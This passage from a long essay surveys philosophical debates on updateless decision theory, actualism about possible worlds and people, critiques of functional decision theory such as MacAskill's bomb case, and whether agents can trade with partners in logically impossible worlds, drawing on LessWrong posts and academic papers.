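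Matolcsi's best candidate for measuring probabilities is a bet whose prize is a happy planet appearing somewhere far away. This works for rain and hyperinflation, but he thinks it fails for more abstract questions. A bet on whether one is in a simulation has to specify whether the planet appears inside or outside it. In a bet on the number of alien civilisations, an extra planet might be worth less if the universe is already full of life. A bet on whether a trading partner exists raises the same problem, because the partner's existence may change what the prize is worth. He prefers to ask which action leads to a better world by his values, taking all possible worlds into account.

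*An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), the last post in Matolcsi's series, treats the weights given to possible worlds as part of his moral outlook. He agrees with Garrabrant that these weights express how much one cares about each world, but he distributes only about 0.1% of his care according to mathematical simplicity, and the rest according to other qualities such as beauty, goodness or drama. He thinks that starting with simplicity alone is cheating, because it appeals to us only after we have seen how well simple physics works. If a voice from a burning bush announced that the world was the most just one possible, and full of miracles, he wouldn't want to dismiss the claim just because he had already picked his prior.

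Matolcsi then relies on observation for much of what Garrabrant explained by simplicity. An agent can decide in advance to get a sword if it sees dragons and not otherwise, then follow whichever part of the policy fits what it sees. Matolcsi reasons that someone in an apparently simple world can do little for the most dramatic worlds. A being there would have to take an interest in simple worlds for some obscure reason, and he gives this a weight of 0.1%, then cuts that to a quarter because the story is so contrived. The 99.9% of his care that doesn't concern simplicity therefore contributes about 0.025%, against 0.1% from the part that does, or a fifth of the total. Further adjustments, chiefly for not knowing what would help such worlds, bring that share down to about 1%, though he admits that he made the numbers up.

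Matolcsi expects trade between worlds with simple laws to be important, and has a fairly convincing idea of how it could work. He finds it much harder to say what beings in the most dramatic possible worlds might want, so for those worlds he recommends becoming wiser and more virtuous rather than gathering resources to bargain with.

He also rejects weights that agents could manipulate. If moments that are easier to describe counted for more, a civilisation could raise its own importance by building the largest obelisk in the universe, since that would make it easy to describe. He declines to care more about a civilisation for that reason. But he worries that being free to choose his weights would let him adjust them in any hard case until he got the answer he wanted. A trader could likewise give a partner's world just enough weight to justify a deal that looked attractive for other reasons.

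*PSA* (2026), a short LessWrong post, argues that the caring measure is unmotivated because probabilities, and perhaps existence itself, shouldn't depend entirely on what people prefer. It suggests adding up everything that happens in all possible worlds without weights, using number systems in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. A commenter objected that counting can't replace probability even for a biased coin, which has two outcomes with unequal chances. The post's author replied that one could still use ordinary quantum weights within a single universe, but acknowledged that an infinite sum may depend on the order in which one adds the worlds. Someone would have to choose that order, and the post suggests that the only principled choice may be the order in which a universal computer would run them.

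## Why think that only actual outcomes matter?

If a prior measures how much an agent cares about each world, an agent makes no mistake by giving no weight to worlds it knows aren't actual. Many philosophers would go further and say that everyone should choose this way. Their views are often called actualism, but the name covers several claims, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

*Metaphysical actualism* is the view that only actual things exist. Warmke, in *Ostrich Actualism*, illustrates the dispute over it with golden mountains and talking donkeys, which are possible but not actual. Possibilists say there are such things, and actualists deny it. David Lewis went furthest in opposing actualism, holding that every possible world is as real as ours and that "actual" works like "here", picking out whichever world the speaker is in. Robert Adams and Robert Stalnaker thought instead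 that possible worlds are abstract things that belong to the actual world. For Adams, a possible world is a complete and consistent story about how everything is, and for Stalnaker it is a way things might have been.

*Moral actualism* is the view that only the interests of actual beings count. In *Axiological actualism*, Parsons (2002) states it as the rule that how any two outcomes compare depends only on how they compare for the people who actually exist.

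*Decision-theoretic actualism* says that an agent should do what is best in the world it knows it is in. A player whom Omega asks for $100 knows that the coin landed tails, so on this view the player should keep the money.

| Thesis | What it restricts | Effect on a deal with an agent known never to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical | What there is | None by itself |
| Moral | Whose interests count | Removes the value of any return that consists in others' welfare |
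| Decision-theoretic | Which outcomes bear on a choice | Rules the deal out |

Ethicists also use the word for a view about whether people's future free choices affect their present obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives the example of someone deciding whether to accept a wedding invitation when they know they would get drunk and ruin the day. That debate has no bearing on trade with possible agents.

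### Why none of the theses entails another

An updateless agent needs a list of ways the world might be and a weight for each. Adams and Stalnaker can supply the list, because on their views the stories describing these ways exist even though all but one are false. Such an agent can believe that only the actual world contains any people or paperclips, and still pay Omega because of what happens in one of the false stories.

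Lewis shows that the reverse combination is possible, since he believed that all other possible worlds exist but defended causal decision theory and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Adams asked why anyone who believed in those worlds should prevent an evil here, when it would happen in some other world anyway. Lewis answered that people may care especially about the inhabitants of their own world.

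Parsons draws on metaphysical actualism to support the moral thesis. If a child who was never born doesn't exist, it is hard to see how its absence could be bad for anyone. But a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, can agree that the child doesn't exist and still think its happiness would have been a reason to have it. A total utilitarian can also accept decision-theoretic actualism, by adding up the happiness each available act would really produce.

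Moral actualists need not accept the decision-theoretic thesis either. An agent that wants beautiful paperclips for their own sake can agree that only actual beings' interests count and still value paperclips in a history that never happened, because its goal doesn't serve anyone's interests. The moral thesis therefore affects the two sides of the earlier bargain differently. If agent 1 wants happy animals for the animals' sake, then animals in a world that never arose don't count, and agent 2's help there is worth nothing to agent 1. Agent 2 can still value paperclips in such a world, so only the decision-theoretic thesis gives both agents a reason to refuse.

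### When a choice decides who exists

Moral actualism is harder to apply when the choice determines which people are actual. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, criticises the view on these grounds, and Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, works through such cases using Hare's distinction between strong and weak actualism. *Strong actualism* judges every option by how it affects the people who are in fact actual. *Weak actualism* judges each option by how it affects the people who would be actual if someone chose it.

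Suppose we can press a button to create Joy, whose life would be worth +10 to her, or do nothing. In a separate case, the button would create Misery, whose life would be worth −10 to her. Never existing counts as 0, and nobody else is affected in either case.

| Case | Version | If we press the button | If we do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Strong | We had to create her | Either choice was permissible |
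| Joy | Weak | Either choice was permissible | Either choice was permissible |
| Misery | Strong | Creating her was wrong | Either choice was permissible |
| Misery | Weak | Creating her was wrong | Creating her would have been wrong |

Many people think that parents do nothing wrong by not having a happy child, but would do wrong by having a child who was sure to be miserable. Weak actualism agrees with them in every row. Strong actualism gives the wrong answer in the last row, where we don't create Misery. She isn't actual, so her suffering doesn't count, and strong actualism implies that creating her would have been permissible, even though it also implies that creating her would be wrong if we did it.

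In a further case, we must create either Misery or Equalmisery, whose life would be just as bad. Strong actualism implies that if we create Misery, we should have created Equalmisery, and if we create Equalmisery, we should have created Misery. We know before choosing that we will do the wrong thing, even though a permissible option will have been available. Hare calls someone in this position "weakly fated" to do wrong. Weak actualism implies that both options are wrong, which is grim but at least doesn't depend on our choice. Spencer thinks this verdict may well be correct.

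Spencer still rejects weak actualism, because he thinks that once Joy exists, it would have been wrong not to create her. On his own view, *stable actualism*, an option is permissible only if it is best for the people who are in fact actual and also best for those who would be actual if we chose it. Creating Misery is therefore wrong whether or not we do it. He notes a similar difficulty in decision theory, where an option can have the highest expected value only because the agent is confident of not taking it.

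The original deal between the two species raises none of these problems. After the accident, nothing species 1 does can bring species 2 into existence. Both versions of moral actualism then ignore species 2's interests, and helping it is a loss of 1 for species 1. *Mistakes with nonexistent people* likewise says that people who won't exist under any of our choices don't matter, but it treats people who would exist under one of them differently.

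Suppose the deal instead requires whichever species survives to recreate the other. Species 1 survives and could rebuild species 2 from preserved genetic material. If it did, species 1 would lose one unit and species 2 would get lives worth 10. Suppose also that gains and losses add up. If species 1 keeps the deal, both species are actual, so keeping it produced +9 and breaking it would have produced 0. Under strong actualism, species 1 was then right to keep the deal. If species 1 breaks the deal, only its own interests count, and keeping the deal would have produced −1, so under strong actualism it was right to break it. Weak actualism permits both choices.

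Neither version ever implies that species 1 acts wrongly by breaking the deal. If the deal is broken, a partner that would exist only if it were kept never exists, and so has no complaint. If the rebuilt species would lead miserable lives, weak actualism implies that keeping the deal would be wrong. Similarly, Parsons concludes from his principle that the welfare a possible person would have can be a reason against creating that person, but never a reason for it.

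Hare thinks that the interests of people who never exist sometimes matter. On his web page, he says that what sometimes matters is what would have happened to the person who would have been in one's position. For example, a woman might have a choice between conceiving now, and having a child who will be harmed by an illness, and waiting to have a healthy one. Conceiving now doesn't make the sick child worse off, since waiting would have produced a different child, but it is still natural to object that *her child* could have been healthy. This reasoning could help a species decide which of two partners to create. It gives much less support to creating a partner at all, because if species 1 breaks the deal, nobody occupies the place that species 2 would have had.

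### Accepting a known loss

The decision-theoretic thesis rules out dealing with absent partners altogether, whatever one thinks of these moral cases. Its defenders have argued for it mainly by attacking functional decision theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe an agent that follows this theory as asking which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, rather than which physical act would. If a predictor has modelled the same function, a different output would also have meant a different prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept that an agent who reasons this way can do badly in the world it actually observes.

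In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result. He describes a case in which functional decision theory violates this principle, which he considers a fatal flaw in the theory.

In his example, someone chooses between two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes that box will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the chooser and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the chooser would take Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right, and her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The chooser is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

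Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, even though the chooser can see the bomb there. A policy of taking Left leads to death in about one in 10<sup>24</sup> cases and otherwise loses nothing, while a policy of taking Right always loses $100. Left is the better policy unless the chooser would pay more than about $10<sup>26</sup> to avoid burning, which is far more money than there is in the world. MacAskill thinks recommending Left is worse than even the least plausible advice from causal or evidential decision theory, both of which say to take Right.

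Schwarz raises a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his example, a blackmailer demands $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin the victim. The blackmailer predicts people's responses extremely well but not infallibly, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen again. According to Schwarz, functional decision theory tells the victim to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely receive such demands. He calls this advice "insane", since the victim has already received the demand and can no longer avoid it.

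The theory recommends refusing only if the predictor is very accurate. Suppose ruin would be as bad as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer targets only people whom it expects to pay. If it errs with probability ε, someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000 × ε on average, and someone who would pay loses $1 × (1 − ε). Refusing is the better policy only if ε is below about one in a million. An updateless agent would therefore also pay any ordinary blackmailer. The two sides disagree only when prediction is nearly perfect, and Schwarz's intuition that one should pay may come partly from more ordinary cases of blackmail.

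### Might the person facing the bomb be a simulation?

A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that he doesn't say what the simulated chooser saw. If the simulation also saw a bomb, anyone who sees a bomb has to consider whether they are the simulation. A simulated chooser who takes Left saves the real one $100.

Suppose the chooser reasons causally and cares only about what happens to the real person. If they expect to take Right, both real and simulated choosers will see a bomb, so the chance of being the simulation is about 1/2, and taking Left is far too dangerous. If they expect to take Left, real choosers will almost never see a bomb, so anyone who sees one is almost certainly the simulation and can safely take Left. Whichever choice they expect to make is therefore the right one, much as in the deal to rebuild species 2.

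The LessWrong user dxu gave a related answer to Schwarz, arguing that the person receiving the demand in the story could be real or only a hypothetical version of the victim. Someone who refuses is probably hypothetical, dxu argued, because the real person would seldom receive a demand. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself. He seems entitled to be sure if the blackmailer works from a theory of human behaviour and never simulates anyone, since no hypothetical victim then has experiences.

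### Judging the policy before the note

Replying to MacAskill, Demski argued that one should judge an agent by how well its policy does on average according to the prior. He also proposed that anyone who describes a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it. The predictor in MacAskill's example is nearly always right, which implies a distribution of outcomes in which people who take Left almost always find no bomb. Demski's agent chooses the policy that does best under that distribution, so the recommendation to take Left doesn't seem bizarre to him.

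MacAskill doubts that anyone should choose by an earlier set of probabilities. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. Choosing by the earlier probabilities seems to mean ordering avocado. Demski replied that the policy can depend on what the agent has learned. If the earlier probability of preferring avocado was 70%, a policy of always ordering it has a 70% chance of getting MacAskill the sandwich he prefers, while a policy of ordering whichever he turns out to like is certain to. The second policy is better by the earlier probabilities, and under it he orders hummus.

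This answers the sandwich example, but that example is easy, like Dai's urn, because what a person does after learning one thing changes nothing for someone who learns the opposite, whereas in the bomb case it does. An actualist can agree that Demski's measure is well defined and still ask why a person who has read the note should use it, since that person really is facing a bomb, however they came to be there.

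### Choosing one's own rule

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the results of following a decision rule. They say that people, whichever theory they hold, should be pleased to learn that their daughter follows functional decision theory, because its followers get more of what they want. They think it would be odd if parents had reason to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

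MacAskill replies that which rule is best for her depends on what the world is like. If he knew what was in a predictor's closed boxes and she did not, he would hope that she took both. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes functional decision theory. A reply on LessWrong points out that one could construct such a case against any theory, and that defenders claim success only on "fair" problems. Roughly, Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if its outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. But whether Newcomb's problem is fair is disputed. Schwarz notes that causal theorists will say its outcome also depends on what the closed box contains, which the player can no longer control.

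MacAskill prefers to evaluate rules and acts separately. A chess player wins by checkmate but plays better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a person may do best by becoming someone who keeps promises and cooperates, even if some of the resulting acts are irrational. He calls this *global* causal decision theory because it applies the same standard to characters, rules and acts. Schwarz suggests that an engineer could instead give an agent different desires. An agent too proud to give in to blackmailers will refuse to pay, and its refusal will be rational under causal decision theory.

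These suggestions let an actualist explain why a reputation for refusing blackmail is worth having without recommending a known loss. They are less useful to someone who wants to trade with a partner that never existed. If many people really face the boxes, nearly all those disposed to take Left save $100, which is a reason to have that disposition. But species 1 went through a single accident, and no real species benefits from species 1's disposition to help.

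Schwarz applies functional decision theory to an agent's own existence in a case he calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, his father might not have had him, so the theory may recommend having them. Suppose a life without children is worth 20 to him, a life with them 10, and never existing 0. The theory then recommends having children if a recommendation against it would have given him more than a 1/2 chance of never existing.

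One commenter objected that the story can't be true of every generation, because someone must have been the first parent to choose. If fathers and sons always choose alike, the regress makes the case incoherent. Schwarz replied that his case isn't deterministic. If the father was only likely to choose the same way, the son can exist and face the decision. An actualist would say the son is giving up 10 units to secure an existence he already has.

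Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdicts from neutral premises. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (July 2026) also describes the debate as an impasse between people with deeply held intuitions.

### Planning under risk

Actualism might seem to rule out ordinary planning. Most insured houses never burn down, and if only actual outcomes matter, their owners appear to gain nothing by insuring them.

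*Doing your best (while making do with less)* (2016), an MIT thesis, says that rational agents rank options by their best estimates of how the options' actual values compare. An option's actual value is the value of the outcome that would really result from it. Agents usually don't know which outcome that is, so they have to estimate its value. The thesis argues that this picture underlies causal decision theory.

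Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, carrying an umbrella has a value of −1, and getting soaked has a value of −10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an actual value of either 0 or −10, and the best estimate of that value is 0.3 × −10 = −3. Carrying it has an actual value of −1, so it is sensible to carry it, even if the day turns out dry. Someone who already knows that the day will be dry should leave it at home, because there is no chance that it will actually rain.

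In the umbrella case, the weights express how likely each outcome is to be real. In the two species' deal, the updateless agent keeps a weight of 1/2 on an outcome it knows isn't real. An actualist can use probabilities to express uncertainty about what is real and object only to giving weight to outcomes known not to be real.

Actualism also does not require a sharp boundary between the improbable and the impossible. As the chance that species 2 survived somewhere falls, the expected gain from helping it gradually shrinks and becomes a loss, as it does for any agent that updates. MacAskill makes the related point that a principle similar to Guaranteed Payoffs would still apply to someone who was only nearly certain of the results.

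Under decision-theoretic actualism, a player may pay to avoid information, which is awkward for the view. Suppose Omega lets a player agree to pay before hearing how the coin landed. Agreeing is worth $4,950 on average, because heads may still be actual. A player who updates on the result will refuse to pay after hearing tails, so Omega, which predicts this, will give them nothing on heads. Such a player would therefore pay up to $4,950 not to hear the result before answering. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage of their theory that its followers don't need to avoid information in this way.

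An actualist can reply that insurance has the same feature. If everyone learned in advance whose house would burn, nobody could insure against fire, and all the owners might have been better off not knowing. It is reasonable to want to remain ignorant when knowledge would prevent a bargain, but it doesn't follow that someone who already knows should act as if they didn't.

### The trades an actualist can accept

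Decision-theoretic actualism is the view that only the actual world matters. It leaves open how an agent's choice may bear on that world, so it allows trade with distant agents that exist. A causal decision theorist will still refuse to help a partner that no signal can reach. Schwarz takes this causal view even of a Prisoner's Dilemma against one's clone. He thinks that one should confess, though he doesn't dispute that the clone is real.

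An actualist who accepts evidential decision theory can cooperate with a perfect clone. In a 1991 paper, the philosopher John Leslie describes a person who has such a clone. If the person kills a bird with a stone, the clone does too, and Leslie calls this relation "quasi-causation". If a distant civilisation certainly exists and will match one's choice, then helping loses 1 and brings back 10, a real gain of 9.

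Such a trade depends on not seeing what the partner did. If a telescope showed that the distant civilisation had already sent its help, an agent following Guaranteed Payoffs would keep its own unit, since it would be certain of the 10 either way. It would also keep its unit if the telescope showed that no help was coming. Partners who can never observe each other avoid this problem, though their isolation also makes the trade hard to set up.

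An actualist can also trade while unsure whether the partner exists, or whether they themselves are real or a simulation the partner is running, because in each case the benefit may be actual. Two parties can make a contract before an accident decides which of them will survive, if both exist when they make it and something in the actual world will enforce it afterwards.

Trade remains ruled out only when an agent has established that its partner exists nowhere and never will. Species 1 can learn from its own planet's fossils that species 2 died out there, but it would need to know a great deal about the rest of reality to be sure that nothing like species 2 lives anywhere else.

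## Can one trade with an agent whose existence would be a contradiction?

A calculation can show that some agents exist nowhere in reality, which fossils can't show about a species. If you work out that the millionth digit of pi is odd, you know that no agent anywhere has a correct proof that it is even. This is true even if Lewis was right that every possible world is real. Any reason to deal with such an agent has to come from the weight it had before you did the calculation.

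It had weight then because you hadn't yet computed the digit and so were logically uncertain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Alexei, a video game player who can hold a whole game in his mind. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, since that is an empirical fact, but he always knows what a sequence of button presses would do in a given game, because he can work it out. People and computers with limited time are uncertain about both empirical and logical facts, and most would bet on an uncomputed digit of pi at the same odds as on a coin.

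Standard probability theory doesn't allow for such bets. It gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what is certain, so someone who is sure of the axioms of arithmetic should already be sure of the digit. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) makes this point and suspects that the right treatment of logical uncertainty won't rely entirely on ordinary probabilities.

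Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin in the counterfactual mugging with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks for $100. Omega adds that it would have paid $10,000 had the digit been odd, but only to someone who would pay on finding it even. For a player who hasn't computed the digit, paying is worth $4,950 on average, as in the original game. But the digit could not have been odd, whereas a coin that landed tails could have landed heads. Nesov thinks this contrast is misleading because players in both games are asking what their own decision process would do with a different fact as input.

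### How Omega would know

In the game with a coin, Omega can run a copy of the player and tell it that the coin landed tails. This is harder with a digit, because the copy can compute the digit itself. In Nesov's example, the 10,001st digit is 5, and the player gets the $10,000 only if they would have paid on an even digit. An accurate copy of this player would compute the digit and get 5, so Omega has to find the part of the copy's program that computes the digit and replace its result with "even". If the altered copy refuses to pay, the real player gets nothing. The altered copy contains no contradiction, since it is an ordinary program with a wrong value in it.

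This works because everything the player knows about the digit comes from one calculation. A commenter asked what Omega would do if the game depended on whether 0 is even. Nesov replied that such a fact affects far more of the player's thinking and would be much harder to change, but he still expected the method to apply. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if 1 were even, and that Omega's result would depend on how Omega was built. There is an objective answer to what the player would do if *told* that the digit was even, but a player could really be told this falsehood, so this version involves no impossible world.

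Dai suggested that a player might also pay without believing that the digit could have been different. If Omega tests altered copies, a player whose calculation gives "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or someone has tampered with the calculation. Paying is then worthwhile if the chance of being the altered copy is above 1 in 101. Simulation arguments about Newcomb's problem use the same reasoning, which no longer supports paying if Omega never runs a copy.

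### Garrabrant's go-between

Garrabrant, who wrote the dialogue about the Game of Life, describes a version with no such copy. Omega asks the player for $1 if the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, Omega pays the player $1,000, provided it predicts that the player would have paid had the digit been odd. If the player thinks odd and even are equally likely, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $1,000 − 1/2 × $1 = $499.50.

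He treats the player who finds an odd digit and the player who finds an even digit as two agents, Odd and Even. Odd has a proof that the digit is odd, and Even has a proof that it is even. The digit is in fact odd, so Even doesn't exist, and Omega doesn't simulate Even. Even would gladly reward Odd for paying the dollar, but Odd knows the reward can never come.

Garrabrant then adds a third agent, which doesn't know the digit and gives each of the other two a 50% chance of existing. This go-between can agree to represent Even for a fee, then pay Odd to pay Omega. Suppose the fee is $100 and Odd's payment is $2.

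| Agent | If the digit is odd | If the digit is even | Expected gain by its own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | $2 − $1 = +$1 | does not exist | +$1 |
| Go-between | −$2 | +$100 | +$49 |
| Even | does not exist | $1,000 − $100 = +$900 | +$900 |

Each party expects to gain as long as Odd gets more than $1 and the go-between charges more than it pays Odd but less than $1,000. Garrabrant takes this to show that agents who trade only with partners they believe may exist can still end up trading, in effect, with agents they know don't exist.

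Even need not exist in this example, but Odd trades with the go-between, which exists and hands over $2. The go-between makes the deal only because it thinks Even may exist, and it loses the $2 because only Even could have paid its fee. So the arrangement still needs an actual partner that has something to give and is unable to do the sum, since a go-between that computed the digit before paying would have no reason to go ahead. Nobody in the example helps an agent they know to be impossible without getting something real in return.

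Garrabrant notes that the go-between could be an earlier stage of the same agent, which will become either Odd or Even when it computes the digit. It then needs no fee, because it wants both of its possible successors to have money. But the earlier stage can't pay Odd afterwards, so if it wants Odd to hand over the dollar, it has to build Odd to do so.

### Quick sums and slow ones

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* turns this into an argument. An AI has to write a successor that will play Nesov's game with the millionth digit, and the AI gets whatever the successor wins. The AI can't compute the digit, but the successor will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 on one parity and loses $100 on the other. If the AI is willing to bet on digits at all, it should accept.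 Telling the successor to compute the digit first wouldn't help, because Omega asks for money only when the digit has the losing parity, so the request already reveals the parity.

An AI that would agree with this choice after doing the calculation must never revise its prior over mathematical statements. It would have to keep honouring bargains that depend on a falsehood, even one that now seems to it as obviously false as 2 + 2 = 5. The post calls this conclusion startling but finds no clear way to avoid it.

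Armstrong advised checking the product in the mugging that depends on 17 × 19 = 323. He adds that this isn't special to mathematics, since a question about one's favourite books may also take a moment's thought. Most people would probably agree, but the expected-value calculation doesn't support checking. For an agent that gave the two answers equal odds, committing to pay before working out the product would be worth $4,950, while checking in order to refuse would be worth nothing. Anyone who would pay for the millionth digit but not for 17 × 19 therefore has to explain why only one of these states of ignorance justifies paying.

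One proposal in the discussion of Dai's posts is that an AI should be updateless only about what its programmer did not know, so it might be updateless about the millionth digit of pi but not the first. Another is that the digit should be harder to compute than the player's behaviour is to predict. If the "coin" were as simple as whether 1 = 1, an agent planning ahead would already know the answer, so it would never have wanted to commit.

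Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) makes the agent's choice depend on computing time. It uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that, like a betting market, assigns prices to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly, chooses a policy using those early prices, and lets the policy draw on the results of a much longer run. Suppose the short run lasts a second and the long one an hour. If the millionth digit takes a minute to compute, the short run prices "even" and "odd" at about 1/2 each, and the agent adopts a policy of paying. The short run is long enough to compute 17 × 19, so the agent refuses to pay in Armstrong's case.

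The choice of one second is arbitrary. With a shorter run, the agent pays in more muggings, but it chooses its policy while still taking much stranger possibilities seriously. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and offers no principled way to set the cut-off. According to one commenter, an AI that ignores too much of what it has learned may give up control to entities we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little may miss out on cooperation across a multiverse.

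*Doubts about Updatelessness* proposes the less arbitrary rule that an agent should learn everything that stays the same in the scenario the predictor considers. Suppose the predictor, Omega, pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1 and asks for $1 if it is 0, and the agent can look at a clue that matches the bit three times in four. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. An agent that looks, and is willing to pay only if the clue is 1, expects 1/2 × (3/4 × $2 − 1/4 × $1) = 62.5 cents. This works only if the clue is the same in the scenario Omega considers. If the clue changes along with the bit, the agent does better to choose before looking. To apply the rule to a digit of pi, the agent has to know which other mathematical facts Omega would change along with the digit.

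Even a well-placed cut-off can have odd results if the game goes on long enough. In Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Omega returns every week to ask for $100 because the same coin toss landed tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each week, so an updateless agent never stops, and after a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay once will have doubts by then, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

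Demski considers a compromise in which an agent is updateless about each fact for a time, then accepts it and stops paying. The usual objection is that an agent that foresaw this would rewrite itself so as never to update. Demski replied that nobody had proved that a fully updateless agent wouldn't rewrite itself too. Demski's later work on self-modifying agents sketches some results of this kind, but they don't show which mathematical facts an agent should ignore. The 2024 post also suggests treating the weights as the outcome of a bargain between hypotheses, in which a hypothesis might accept losing $100 once but not over and over forever.

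### What happens in an impossible world?

All these calculations assume that Even gets $1,000 if Odd would pay. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so it also implies that Even gets nothing. If the digit is odd, then either the digit is odd or Omega pays $1,000. If the digit is also not odd, then Omega pays $1,000. The same two steps prove that Omega pays nothing, that every animal is happy and that no animal is. A prior can give such a world a weight, but the weight is useless until something determines what the world contains and how good it is.

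Everyday statements about what would have happened raise a milder form of the problem. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post, quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of a piece of butter that nobody heated. If an "if" statement were true whenever its first part is false, it would be true both that the butter would have melted at 150°F and that it would not have. Goodman concluded that we must mean something else by such statements. We can imagine a consistent situation in which someone heats the butter and little else changes, and ask what happens there, but no consistent situation has a different millionth digit of pi.

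A commenter on Nesov's post asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone using long multiplication would say 38, because the last digit comes from 3 × 3. But a computer working in binary adds 13 to 26 and gets 39, without multiplying 3 by 3 separately. The answer depends on the method of calculation, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one method over another.

Functional decision theory has the same difficulty, because a fixed decision function mathematically cannot give a different output for the same input. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to compute the outcome if it did, and that they call this the theory's main open question. He asks why the agent can't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses differently, which is possible. This may rescue the theory's treatment of choice, but it doesn't help Odd, whose partner could exist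 only if the digit itself were different.

### Making sense of contradictions

Some philosophers allow impossible worlds as well as possible ones. An impossible world is a description that may contain a contradiction but need not contain everything that follows from it. One such world has an even millionth digit, an Omega that keeps its promises and an Even with $1,000. This blocks the two-step proof, because the world isn't closed under logic. But in another impossible world, the digit is even and Omega pays nothing. A trader needs a reason to give the first world more weight, and allowing impossible worlds doesn't supply one.

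*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which draws on Paul Christiano's ideas, tries to derive the weights from the lengths of proofs. The first attempt built theories axiom by axiom and kept only those with no short proof of a contradiction. This can get stuck, because both an axiom and its negation may quickly lead to a contradiction. The second attempt scored complete theories by how many consistency tests they passed, but it made some statements imply both a claim and its opposite.

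The third attempt takes a theory such as ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and generates random proofs in it, with short proofs more likely than long ones. To estimate what paying would bring, the agent takes all the proofs that paying leads to some particular amount and weights each amount by its share of their total probability. The contradiction still implies everything, but most of what it implies gets very little weight. Suppose each extra binary digit halves a proof's probability. A direct proof that paying brings $1,000 takes 200 digits, and one that first derives the contradiction and then concludes that paying brings nothing takes 220. The direct proof counts about a million times as much, so the agent expects almost exactly $1,000.

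An agent that gives equal weight to the "even" and "odd" theories might also accept a straight bet on the digit even when it could have computed the answer. To avoid this, the agent chooses which program to run next as well as what to answer. It can then compute the digit for a straight bet and still pay in the mugging. The post presents this as solving its puzzle, given a suitable prior. Dai's readers discussed a similar rule, under which Omega would accept whichever account of the player's behaviour had the shorter proof. One objected that a digit might happen to have a very short proof, and asked why the player should lose money because of that.

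Logical inductors avoid the contradiction differently. An inductor that hasn't yet settled the digit can assign odd and even a probability of about 1/2 each and plan for both. At that stage Even is part of a hypothesis that hasn't been refuted, so the inductor can predict Even's behaviour as it would any other possible partner's. This explains the go-between's reasoning, but it doesn't give Odd a reason to act on the go-between's beliefs once the inductor has settled the digit.

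*Doubts about Updatelessness* goes further and argues that there is no well-defined fact about what an advanced inductor would believe if the digit were different. Its beliefs are prices set by a vast number of traders, which compute digits of pi by many methods, some of them encrypted or self-checking. To change the digit consistently, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics. If Omega alters only the calculations it can find, it will treat similar agents differently. Suppose the true digit earns a reward, and two agents that behave the same way in reality are willing to pay only if their own calculation gives that digit. One agent's calculations are hidden, so Omega's altered copy of it still gets the true digit and agrees to pay, and the agent collects the reward. Omega finds and changes the other agent's calculation, so that copy refuses to pay and the agent gets nothing.

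According to the post, these problems are about influencing the computation that the predictor runs, and have little to do with caring about impossible worlds. An advanced agent can even get the better outcome in either case. If the digit is the losing one, it keeps its dollar. If the digit is the winning one, it adopts a policy of paying whenever it seems to see the wrong digit, which tricks Omega into rewarding it. This argument is persuasive when there is a predictor like Omega, but two strangers trying to help each other from worlds that contradict each other have no such predictor to influence, and neither could give the other anything real.

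The remaining response is to care about the hypotheticals directly. In an online discussion, one participant asked whether you would pay a penny now to save your loved ones if some faraway digit of pi is even, and also if it is odd. You probably would, even though you know one of the cases is impossible, because either might be the real one. Once you had computed the digit, paying another penny to save your family in the impossible case would seem pointless, so the example doesn't distinguish updateless care from ordinary caution.

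Garrabrant's concern for the creatures in the Game of Life doesn't support this kind of care either. The automaton's rules are consistent and determine what happens to the creatures, even if nobody ever runs it. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that agents care about structures, whereas logical statements only describe them. No structure fits a contradictory description. Someone can still choose to value the description, but they then have to decide what it contains as well as how much to care about it.

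### Bargaining when one side knows more mathematics

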